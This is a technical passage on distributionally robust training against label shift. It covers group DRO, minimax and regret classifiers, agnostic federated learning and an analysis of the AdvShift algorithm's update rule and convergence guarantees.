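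These results also don't apply when the training loss is also the one that matters at test time, as is common in regression. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Hu and colleagues found that robust training at r = 0.5 cut the worst-case logistic loss in the example ball from 1.96 to 1.38. But the ordinary error rose from 10.0% to 11.5%, which by the formula above raises the worst-case error from about 50% to 52%. Theorem 1 also doesn't apply when some mistakes count more than others, because the loss then takes more than two values and its average no longer determines the worst case.

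### Restricting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They propose that the user sort the training data into groups, and that all the examples in a group get the same weight. The adversary can then change each group's share of the data but not the distribution within a group. The groups can be classes, subcategories such as types A, B and C of flu, or the times and places where the data were collected. Theorem 1 no longer holds, because its proof averages weights across all the mistakes, and mistakes in different groups may now have different weights.

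When the groups are classes and the divergence is KL, this is the label ball. Zhang and colleagues later adopted the same objective and contributed an algorithm that could handle ImageNet. Training still amounts to a form of ordinary training, but each class y is weighted by π_y / p_y, so it aims at the best classifier for a label distribution different from the training one.

For the Pearson divergence and a small radius, Hu and colleagues split the worst-case error into two parts:

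worst-case error = average error + √r × (standard deviation of the group errors)

The small-radius approximation for the KL ball has the same form, with √(2r) in place of √r. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both parts by cross-validation and choosing a radius that balances them acceptably.

They tested the remedy on eight datasets, using linear models, cross-entropy loss and a KL radius of 0.5, and averaged the results over 50 random train-test splits. The table shows results for five of these datasets, with classes as groups. For all three methods, the worst case is taken over the label distributions in the KL ball.

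| Dataset | Average error: ERM | Example ball | Label ball | Worst case: ERM | Example ball | Label ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

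Training on the example ball gave a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets. Its results on the worst label distribution were erratic, nine points better than ERM on the blood dataset and eight points worse on satimage. Hu and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to outliers.

Training on the label ball gave the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was satimage, where it matched ERM's worst-case error but raised the average error by seven points. The drawback of this training is clearest on blood, where the error without any shift is 33.4% instead of 22.4%.

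Average error can increase even more when the groups are subcategories. In one test, Hu and colleagues merged the classes of the letter dataset into two and used the original classes as groups. Worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but average error rose from 17.5% to 34.2%.

The evaluation used the same groups, divergence and radius as the training, which favoured the remedy. The results show that the robustness carries over to held-out examples.

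### Later responses

Hanselle and colleagues still cite the 2018 conference version of the result without disputing it. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of the examples. If the average 0-1 error is e, its CVaR is e/α, capped at 100%, so it too depends only on the average error.

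Zhai and colleagues then show that the result does not hold for randomised classifiers. Suppose five classifiers each have a 10% error, and no two misclassify the same example. Picking one of them at random for each input still gives an average error of 10%, but no example has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. The CVaR at α = 10% falls from 100% to 20%, and the worst-case error in a KL ball of radius 0.1 falls from 25.7% to 14.4%. Zhai and colleagues also prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

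In their example, however, at least four of the five classifiers are right on every data point, so a majority vote would be simpler than randomising and make no mistakes. Randomising is more useful when no deterministic combination does so well.

Another solution is to let the adversary move examples as well as reweight them. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance allow this. That distance measures how far data have to move to turn one distribution into another. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) applies these balls to the 0-1 loss. The worst case then depends on how close the correctly classified examples lie to the decision boundary, so two classifiers with the same ordinary error can have different worst-case errors. This protects against altered inputs, which is a different problem from a change in class shares.

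The remedy itself runs into difficulty with large neural networks because, as with importance weighting, the weights have little effect once a network fits its training data perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports that training against the worst of several predefined groups fails for this reason. The network does badly on some groups at test time because it generalises poorly on them, and this doesn't show up in the training losses being reweighted.

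## Training for the worst class with no limit on the shift

When the groups are classes and the radius is unlimited, the adversary can choose any label distribution, so training minimises the error on the worst class. This min-max criterion, which Saerens and colleagues mention, is much older than the KL version.

### The least favourable prior

Suppose a program gives each X-ray a score x between 0 and 1 and flags the patient as ill if the score is above a threshold t. The scores of ill patients have density 2x, and those of healthy patients have density 4(1 − x)³. The program then misses a share t² of the ill patients and wrongly flags a share (1 − t)⁴ of the healthy ones. If a share π of patients are ill, its error is

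error = π t² + (1 − π)(1 − t)⁴

For a fixed threshold, the overall error changes linearly with π. If 10% of the training patients are ill, the best threshold is 2/3. The program then misses 44.4% of ill patients, wrongly flags 1.2% of healthy ones, and has an overall error of 5.6%.

The best threshold depends on π. The best classifier for a known prior is called the Bayes rule for that prior, and its error is the Bayes error. At each π, the Bayes error is the lowest value among the straight lines, so it is a concave function of π, curving downwards like an arch. Wang and Tang (2012) note in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* that the line for each Bayes rule is tangent to this curve at the prior for which the rule is optimal.

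| Share of patients who are ill | Threshold 0.67 (best at 10% ill) | Best threshold for that share | Threshold 0.38 (minimax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| 30% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 14.6% |
| 55.3% | 25.1% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| 100% | 44.4% | 0% | 14.6% |

The Bayes error peaks when 55.3% of patients are ill, which makes this the least favourable prior. At that prior, the best threshold is 0.38, which gives an error of 14.6% on both ill and healthy patients, so its overall error is 14.6% whatever the proportion of ill patients. Every other classifier has an error of at least 14.6% at the least favourable prior, so none can have a lower worst-case error. The Bayes rule for the least favourable prior is therefore the minimax classifier.

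The least favourable prior can differ from the balanced one. Training on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients would give a threshold of 0.41, with error rates of 16.8% on the ill and 12.1% on the healthy.

The guarantee comes with a higher error if the population doesn't change. With 10% of patients ill, the minimax classifier has an error of 14.6%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary classifier. It does better only if more than 31% of patients are ill, a shift of about 0.17 nats.

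The least favourable prior is 0.63 nats from the training distribution. The proof above requires only that the adversary can choose this prior, so training against any KL ball with a radius above 0.63 nats gives the same classifier as training with no limit. By contrast, the worst-case error of a fixed ordinary classifier keeps rising until the radius reaches ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

The proof also needs a Bayes rule with a flat line, which a restricted family of classifiers may not contain. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, construct a case where two thresholds are equally good at the least favourable prior, but each favours a different class. Choosing between them at random for each input makes the class errors equal. The problem did not arise in their simulations, and they suggest that a more complex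 classifier is a better remedy than randomising. With three or more classes, the least favourable prior may also give an easy class no weight, and that class can then have a lower error than the others.

Training a neural network as the minimax classifier alternates two steps. The first trains the network with each class's learning rate multiplied by π_y / p_y. The second raises π_y for classes with above-average loss and lowers it for the rest, using an exponential factor. On a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes of similar size, ordinary training gave a worst-class error of 6.1%. Making the classes exactly equal in size reduced it only to 5.9%, while minimax training reduced it to 2.9%.

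### Error and regret

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues object that minimax training can be too pessimistic. In a direct-marketing campaign, the worst population contains no buyers, so a minimax classifier may recommend contacting nobody. They propose minimising the maximum regret instead. The regret at π is the classifier's expected cost minus the lowest cost any classifier could achieve at π.

Under 0-1 loss, if every prior is possible, minimizing the maximum regret is the same as minimizing the worst-class error. A classifier's regret is its expected loss, which is linear in the prior, minus the lowest achievable loss, which is concave in the prior. Regret is therefore highest at a corner, where the whole population belongs to one class. Always predicting that class gives zero error there, so the regret at that corner equals the classifier's error on that class.

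Minimax error and minimax regret differ when correct answers have different values. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues used insurance company data in which 6% of people were buyers, and set a gain of 17 for contacting a buyer and a cost of 1 for contacting anyone else. The minimax classifier never lost more than 0.02 per person, but its regret reached 16.32, which implies that it contacted only about 4% of buyers. The minimax-regret classifier contacted 87% of non-buyers and about 95% of buyers, and its maximum regret was 0.92.

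Minimising the highest error and minimising the highest regret also give different classifiers when the adversary has a limited range, even with the 0-1 error. In the X-ray example, a KL ball of radius 0.154 around the training distribution contains every population with up to 30% of patients ill. Minimising the highest error in the ball gives a threshold of 0.52, with errors of 11.8% when 30% of patients are ill and 7.5% when 10% are. Minimising the highest regret gives a threshold of 0.64, with errors of 13.5% and 5.6%. The regret classifier does almost as well as ordinary training when there is no shift, but has a somewhat higher error in the worst population. The KL objective of Zhang and colleagues uses the loss rather than the regret, so it puts less weight on performance without a shift.

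### Agnostic federated learning

Federated learning trains one central model on data that stay on many phones or other devices, called clients. The usual method weights each client by how much data it supplies. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that this mixture may not match the people who will use the model. In their example, the training data come mostly from owners of expensive phones, 70% of whom are technical users, while most phones in use belong to a population where only 5% are. They propose

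min_θ max_λ Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ)

where L_k is the mean loss on domain k (a client or a cluster of similar clients) and λ can be any mixture of the domains, or any mixture in a chosen set. If each domain is a class, this is worst-class training.

At each step, the algorithm estimates the losses from a random sample. It moves θ to reduce the weighted loss and increases each λ_k in proportion to the loss on its domain. The new λ may no longer be a valid mixture, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest valid mixture. After the last step, it returns the average of the parameters over all steps. According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), for convex losses, the gap between the worst-case loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

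Mohri and colleagues also show that a rare domain loosens their bound on the difference between training and test loss. The bound contains a sampling term proportional to √(s/m), where m is the number of examples and s, the skewness, is one plus the largest chi-squared divergence of λ from the training proportions. If a clinic has 10,000 X-rays, ten of them from pneumonia patients, and an adversary can put all the weight on pneumonia, then s is 1,000 and the sampling term is as large as it would be for a dataset of ten examples.

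They therefore added a penalty on the chi-squared divergence to the objective, which keeps λ near the training proportions, much as a KL ball does. They did this because small domains have little data, not because they believed large shifts were unlikely.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the highest mean loss over predefined groups, which they call group DRO. Each group combines a label with an attribute that tends to accompany it in the training data. They used three datasets:

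- Waterbirds contains 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 appear on land.
- CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in contradictions, and the smallest group has 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

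Shifts among these groups go beyond label shift, since moving waterbirds from water to land changes the images within a class, but the training problem is the same as for classes.

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group g, computes the loss ℓ, and applies

q_g ← q_g exp(η ℓ)

where η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on the example, multiplied by q_g. The weights are thus an exponential tilt of the losses accumulated so far. Nothing pulls them back towards the training shares. If one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's and η is 0.01, the ratio of their weights grows tenfold for every 460 updates per group, until the network improves on the harder group or nearly all the weight is there.

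For convex losses, the gap again shrinks as 1/√T, but the bound is also proportional to the number of groups. By that bound, 1,000 classes would need about 60,000 times as many steps as four groups, although a bound of this kind may be far from what happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that the main experiments with both methods used ten groups or fewer, and they later tried the agnostic method on ImageNet. (Sagawa and colleagues do report one supplementary experiment with 64 groups.)

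### The overfitting problem

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM in three settings: standard training until the network fits its training data, training with a much stronger ℓ2 penalty on large parameters, and early stopping. All numbers are test accuracies.

| Dataset and setting | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
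| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
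| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI. Both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, which left the adversary almost no loss to reweight.

A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it fits poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. These networks can also memorise less, so most of the difference remains on test data. The penalty did not help the language model on MultiNLI, but stopping early did.

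Waterbirds with standard training is an exception. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, even though both networks fit the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. The gain may arise because the group weights matter early in training, while the losses are still large, and so influence which of the many perfect fits the network reaches. The paper does not test this explanation.

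Even a regularised network generalises less well on small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its number of examples and C is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Minimax methods designed for scarce classes also aim to address this problem.

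A simpler alternative gives every group the same total weight. After tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. So on the image datasets, equal weights achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM without an adversary. On MultiNLI, equal weights gave 64.8%, worse than ERM's 66.4% and much worse than group DRO's 77.7%.

Fixed weights can also fail because neural networks have non-convex losses. With a convex loss, the robust solution always minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

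Training for the worst group has now also been applied to language models. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics prompts by how often the model currently solves them, so the groups change as the model improves. An adversary gives more weight to the groups with high losses. Across three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was on average 10.6% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

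### A cap on each class

Another way to restrain the adversary is to cap the share of each class at 1/k, where k is a whole number. The adversary then puts 1/k of the population in each of the k hardest classes, so the worst-case loss is the average of the k highest class losses. Minimizing this loss is worst-class training when k = 1. When k equals the number of classes, the loss is the balanced error, which does not depend on the training shares, so no value of k gives ERM unless the training data are balanced.

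In the three-class example with errors of 10%, 20% and 40%, the adversary with k = 2 puts half the population in B and half in C, and the error is 30%. This population is 0.41 nats from the training distribution. In a KL ball of that radius, the worst label distribution is 7% A, 16% B and 76% C, and the error is 34.5%.

The cap sets class weights using only the order of the class errors, while the exponential tilt also uses the size of the differences and leaves some weight on every class. With 1,000 balanced classes and k = 100, the cap limits each class to 1% of the population. The smallest KL ball that contains an even spread over 100 classes has a radius of 2.3 nats and lets one class reach about 43%. The cap is therefore safer when the error estimate for a single class is unreliable. However, a tiny change in the errors of two classes near the cutoff can move one from a share of 1/k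 to zero and the other from zero to 1/k.

### Hard classes and wrong labels

Training for the worst class can damage the other classes when the worst one is hard for a reason that training can't fix. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, but 40% of the images labelled B actually show A. A classifier that identifies every image correctly has measured errors of 0% on A and 40% on B. It can reduce the error on B only by calling some images of A "B". If it does this to a share s of them, the measured errors are s on A and 0.4(1 − s) on B. Minimax training makes the two equal, at 28.6%, so the classifier now gets more than a quarter of the images of A wrong to match incorrect labels.

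A KL ball prevents this only if its radius is small. The least favourable prior in this example has 71% of the population in class B, which is 0.095 nats from the training distribution. If the radius is smaller than that, the robust classifier leaves class A alone, and if it is larger, the result is the same as with no limit.

Random labels cause similar damage between domains. Mohri and colleagues give an example with two domains and a single input, whose label is always 1 in the first domain and a coin toss in the second. Training on equal amounts of both gives label 1 a probability of 3/4. The agnostic solution lowers it to 1/2, which reduces the cross-entropy in the coin-toss domain from 0.84 to 0.69 but raises it in the predictable domain from 0.29 to 0.69. Mohri and colleagues count this in the agnostic method's favour because the worst-case loss falls. But people in the predictable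 domain lose a useful prediction, and because nobody can predict a coin toss, those in the other domain gain very little.

Subtracting the lowest achievable loss in each domain, in the spirit of minimax regret, gives a probability of 0.8 instead. The loss in each domain is then 0.22 above its lowest achievable value. This correction works for domains but not for classes. A classifier can always achieve zero error on a single class by predicting that class every time, so the subtraction doesn't remove any of the error caused by wrong labels.

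Fairness and safety are the reasons to accept a higher loss on other classes. Mohri and colleagues define "good-intent fairness" as minimising the highest loss over protected groups, such as people of different races, so that training doesn't fit one group at the expense of another. On this view, a better average doesn't make up for failing one group. For safety, training for the worst class gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of classes, and the class with the highest error may also be the one where mistakes do most harm, such as missed pneumonia. If the harms are known, though, weighting the loss by them is more direct than hoping the worst class is also the most important.

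The CelebA results support the fairness argument. With standard training, the network got 59% of its worst group wrong. Group DRO with early stopping reduced this to 12%, while average accuracy fell by only three points. The group was learnable, so its high error came from the training procedure. Mohri and colleagues say their method addresses only this kind of bias and can't correct bias in the data. Wrong labels are a data problem, so it makes sense to inspect the labels of the worst class before training for it.

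## AdvShift: training a network against label distributions in a KL ball

Zhang and colleagues propose AdvShift, an algorithm for training a network against label distributions in a KL ball of radius r. Like group DRO, it updates the network and the adversary in turn, but it also pulls the adversary's label distribution π back towards the training label distribution whenever π leaves the ball.

### One training step

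The adversary's distribution π starts uniform. If the training data is balanced, the uniform distribution is the centre of the ball, but for the pneumonia clinic it would be 2.8 nats from the centre. Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Draw an ordinary mini-batch of b training examples, ignoring π.
2. Compute the network's gradient with each example weighted by π_y / p_y:

   g_θ = (1/b) Σ_i (π_{y_i} / p_{y_i}) ∇_θ ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ)

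3. Pass this gradient to the usual optimiser, which updates θ. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum.
4. Estimate the loss on each class from the same batch, using the updated network:

   g_y = (1 / (b p_y)) Σ_{i: y_i = y} ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ)

5. Set α to zero if KL(π‖p) is below r and to a fixed positive number if it is above r. Then update the adversary, where η is a step size and C makes the shares sum to one:

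   π_y ← (π_y p_y^α)^{1/(1+α)} exp(η g_y) / C

The gradient in step 2 is correct on average for a population with label distribution π, by the importance-weighting identity, but the weights make it noisier. With three balanced classes and π = (0.224, 0.224, 0.552), which is 0.1 nats from uniform, the effective sample size is 82% of the batch by the usual formula. With 1,000 balanced classes, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise one class from 0.1% of the population to 3.7%. Each image of that class then has a weight of 37, and the effective sample size falls to 43% of the batch.

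### Sampling from π and projecting onto the ball

A more direct method would draw examples from π, so that the gradient needs no weights, and move π to the nearest point of the ball after every adversary step. Namkoong and Duchi's 2016 algorithm for balls of distributions over examples alternates steps this way. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) points out that each step involves solving a convex optimisation problem.

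Zhang and colleagues object that most data-loading software for ImageNet makes it hard to sample from π, which changes at every step. They also found that, with 1,000 classes, a general-purpose SciPy solver took more than a minute per projection to satisfy the constraint to within 1%. The projections in a training run of 100,000 steps would therefore take about 69 days.

The sampling objection is the stronger of the two. The projection is slow because of the solver and because the paper measures distance in the ordinary Euclidean way. If one measures distance by KL divergence instead, the nearest point of the ball is proportional to

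(π_y p_y^α)^{1/(1+α)}

for some α. Only α is unknown, and bisection finds it quickly. This is the same expression as in step 5, except that AdvShift fixes α in advance.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

AdvShift allows the adversary to leave the ball but charges it γ_c for each nat beyond the radius:

max_π Σ_y π_y L_y(θ) − γ_c max(0, KL(π‖p) − r)

Proposition 1 in the paper states that this problem has the same solution as the constrained one for every γ_c above some finite threshold. The proposition requires a bounded loss and at least one training example of every class.

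The threshold for γ_c is the multiplier λ from the exact solution, because λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius. If γ_c is larger than λ, moving out of the ball increases the penalty more than the loss. For example, if three balanced classes have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the radius r is 0.1, then λ is 1.11. With γ_c = 5, the adversary's best choice is on the boundary of the ball, but with γ_c = 0.8 it is 0.19 nats from p, almost twice the radius.

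The threshold changes as the classes' losses change during training, so γ_c needs some margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest finding γ_c by bisection.

### The closed-form update

The adversary doesn't solve the penalised problem in full at every step. It uses mirror ascent, which improves the objective while charging for distance from the current distribution π_t. Here the distance is a KL divergence:

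max_π Σ_y π_y g_y − γ_c max(0, KL(π‖p) − r) − KL(π‖π_t) / (2s)

The step size s controls how far π can move. (The paper calls it λ.) With a squared Euclidean distance in the last term, the solution would have to satisfy an equation containing both π_y and ln π_y, which has no simple closed form. With KL, only logarithms remain. If the new π lies outside the ball, setting the derivative to zero gives

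g_y − γ_c ln(π_y / p_y) − (1/2s) ln(π_y / π_{t,y}) = the same constant for every class

Solving for π_y gives the update in step 5, with α = 2γ_c s and η = 2s / (1 + α). If the new π lies inside the ball, the penalty is zero and so is α. This result is the paper's Lemma 2. The lemma and its proof give different constants for η, and neither matches the one here. The discrepancy has no practical effect because Zhang and colleagues tune η by experiment.

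Dividing the update by p_y and taking logarithms shows what it does:

ln(new π_y / p_y) = ln(π_y / p_y) / (1 + α) + η g_y + constant

Inside the ball, each step adds η times the class's loss to the log-ratio, as group DRO does. Outside the ball, the step also divides all the log-ratios by 1 + α. If π started at p and the estimated losses never changed, the log-ratios would remain proportional to the losses, up to a constant. The adversary would then be an exponential tilt at every step, and only the strength of the tilt would vary.

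### A step that overshoots

With three balanced classes, r = 0.1, α = 1 and π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the divergence from p is 0.148 nats, so π is outside the ball and the pull-back applies. Because p is uniform and α = 1, the pull-back replaces each share with its square root and rescales. Before the loss term is applied, this gives (0.268, 0.268, 0.464), which is 0.037 nats from p. Halving the log-ratios cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so the pull-back moves any π slightly outside the ball to a point well inside it.

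AdvShift overshoots because it chooses α from the position of π before the step, while Lemma 2 defines α by the position after the step. Without the loss term, neither α = 0 nor α = 1 satisfies Lemma 2 here, because α = 0 leaves π outside the ball, where α should be 1, and α = 1 moves π inside, where α should be 0. The exact solution has α = 0.22 and lies on the boundary, at (0.224, 0.224, 0.552).

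Lemma 2 excludes this case by assuming that the new π is not exactly on the boundary. But the worst distribution in a KL ball is normally on the boundary, so the lemma does not cover the distribution that the adversary should reach.

The loss term only partly makes up for the overshoot. The next table continues the example with fixed losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and η = 0.1.

| Step | π | KL(π‖p) | Pull-back at the next step |
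|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.600 | 0.148 | yes |
| 1 | 0.255, 0.255, 0.489 | 0.052 | no |
| 2 | 0.243, 0.243, 0.514 | 0.069 | no |
| 3 | 0.231, 0.231, 0.539 | 0.089 | no |
| 4 | 0.218, 0.218, 0.564 | 0.111 | yes |
| 5 | 0.265, 0.265, 0.470 | 0.040 | no |

The divergence of the adversary's distribution π rises to the radius of the ball, falls and rises again. Zhang and colleagues note that their rule for α works well as long as π doesn't cross the radius often. A smaller η makes crossings less frequent, but the divergence still falls about as far after each one. With a very small η, the divergence in this example averages 0.058 over a cycle, so the network trains against a ball little more than half as large as intended.

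A smaller α would help more. With α = 0.05, the pull-back from the boundary would reduce the divergence only to 0.091.

### Practical settings

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 outside the ball "for simplicity" and tune only η. By the formulas above, γ_c is then 1/(2η), so a larger step size η means a weaker penalty. When η is 0.1, γ_c is 5. In the three-class example, any η above 0.45 would make γ_c smaller than the threshold of 1.11, and the adversary would settle outside the ball.

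AdvShift estimates the label distribution p during training with a moving average that, at each step, gives 99.9% weight to the old estimate and 0.1% to the label shares in the new batch (β = 0.999). This suits data that arrive as a stream, but for a fixed dataset, counting the labels once would be simpler and exact.

They chose β so that the average's half-life, about 690 steps, roughly matches one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A batch must therefore contain about 1,850 images, fewer than two per class. This makes the class-loss estimates in step 4 very noisy. About 16% of classes have no image in a given batch, so their estimated loss is zero. If every image of a class has a loss of 1, the estimate is 0.54 when the batch contains one such image and 2.16 when it contains four. The estimates are right on average, but the update puts them in an exponent, where a single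 large value can change π a lot.

The adversary clips each class loss at 2 to limit this effect. A cross-entropy of 2 corresponds to a probability of 13.5% for the true label. An untrained network spreads its probability over all 1,000 classes and has a loss of about 6.9 on each, so at the start of training every class loss is clipped to 2 and the adversary can't separate hard classes from easy ones. Later in training, it still treats a class with a loss of 2.5 the same as one with a loss of 5. The clip also limits the influence of mislabelled images, which often have very high losses.

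The last setting is a small constant ε, which Zhang and colleagues add to the adversary's distribution π to keep every class's share away from zero. The slope of KL(π‖p) is infinite where a share is zero, which can make the updates unstable. The constant also helps classes with tiny shares recover. Each update multiplies the shares, so a tiny share grows slowly even if the class's loss becomes high. With η = 0.1 and a loss 1.0 above that of the other classes, a tiny share needs about 70 steps to grow a thousandfold, and during that time the class has almost no effect on training.

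### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of AdvShift finds a nearly stationary point in O(ε⁻⁸) steps. (This ε is the tolerance and has nothing to do with the constant added to π.)

Let F(θ) be the highest value the adversary can reach in the penalised problem. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the theorem concerns reaching a stationary point, where the slope of F is zero, rather than the lowest F. But F can have a kink where every class has the same loss, because all distributions in the ball are then equally bad for the network but give different gradients.

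The function |x| has a kink at its minimum. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the slope at x = 0.001 gives no sign that the minimum is close. The theorem therefore measures the slope of a smoothed function, the Moreau envelope:

F_K(θ) = min_w { F(w) + K‖w − θ‖² }

where K limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. A point θ is ε-stationary if the gradient of F_K there has a length of at most ε. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, show that some point within ε/(2K) of such a θ has a subgradient of F no longer than ε. (A subgradient generalises the slope to kinks.) For |x|, every x within ε/(2K) of zero qualifies. The definition says nothing about how low F is, so a stationary point may still have a high worst-case loss.

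The proof bounds the average squared gradient length over T steps by a constant times T^(−1/4). Setting this equal to ε² gives T proportional to ε⁻⁸, so halving ε can take 256 times as many steps. Ignoring constants, the bound gives 100 million steps for ε = 0.1, far more than is normally used to train a network on ImageNet. The theorem shows that the method makes progress in the long run, but it doesn't predict the result of a normal training run.

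Lin and colleagues had already proved the same rate for plain stochastic gradient descent-ascent, which takes one gradient step for each player in turn. Both proofs require the network to move much more slowly than the adversary. For a run of 100,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues' proof uses step sizes of about 0.0002 for the network and 0.06 for the adversary. Even where a tiny change in θ makes the worst π change abruptly, the worst-case loss changes only slightly. If θ moves slowly enough, the adversary has time to catch up.

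The theorem assumes that:

- both gradient estimates are correct on average, and their noise is limited;
- the objective is smooth and has bounded slopes;
- the objective is concave in π;
- π never gets further than some fixed divergence from p.

According to Zhang and colleagues, clipping the loss and adding the constant to π can enforce the bounds. However, they clip the loss only for the adversary, so the network minimises one loss while the adversary maximises another. The theorem covers only games where both share one objective. The theorem also assumes the exact mirror-ascent step, which doesn't overshoot, and gradient descent without momentum. Its bound is an average over the whole run, so it applies to the network at a randomly chosen step and not necessarily to the final one.

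Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Convex Min-Max Optimization*, give a procedure with a faster guaranteed rate. It adds a penalty on the distance between θ and a fixed centre. If the penalty is strong enough, the problem becomes convex in θ, and a standard method can solve it approximately. The procedure then moves the centre to that solution and repeats. About ε⁻² rounds are enough, and round t takes about t² steps, so the total is about ε⁻⁶ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε then multiplies this bound by about 64 instead of 256. However, the user has to run nested loops and choose a penalty strong enough for the network's curvature, which is hard to know for a deep network.

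Rafique and colleagues also prove a faster rate, about n/ε² + 1/ε⁴ for n data points, when the adversary's objective includes a strongly convex penalty. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from p would qualify, but AdvShift's doesn't because it is zero throughout the ball.

More recent methods keep the single loop and improve the rate. *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) gives a method that takes O(ε⁻⁴) iterations by reducing the noise in the gradients. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex--(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) still lists ε⁻⁸ as the rate for stochastic gradient descent-ascent. Such rates need careful comparison because papers define stationarity differently. Lin and colleagues show that a point may have to meet a tolerance of ε² under one common definition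 to guarantee a tolerance of ε under theirs.

### Solving for the worst distribution directly

Computing the exponential tilt takes a fraction of a second, even with 1,000 classes. One could therefore keep a running average of the loss on each class, compute the tilt from these averages and use it to weight the gradients. This would be simpler than AdvShift's adversary, since it needs no γ_c, α or η, and it would always keep π within the ball.

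In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) used a similar method to train a network that translates between English and several other languages. Their groups were language pairs, and their ball used the chi-squared divergence. They kept a moving average of the loss on each pair. After each pass through the data, they found the worst mixture by bisection and drew the data for the next pass from it. This removes most of the difficulty of sampling from π, since the data loader needs a new distribution only once per pass. They preferred resampling because weighted gradients worked badly with their Transformer networks, which are very sensitive to the learning rate.

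An experiment on a dataset with four languages compared this method with alternating gradient steps for the same objective. It measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

| Adversary and training method | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared ball, alternating gradient steps | 24.57 | 19.99 |
| Chi-squared ball, exact solution and resampling | 25.06 | 20.72 |
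| CVaR, exact solution at each step | 23.97 | 19.82 |
| CVaR, exact solution and resampling | 24.52 | 19.82 |

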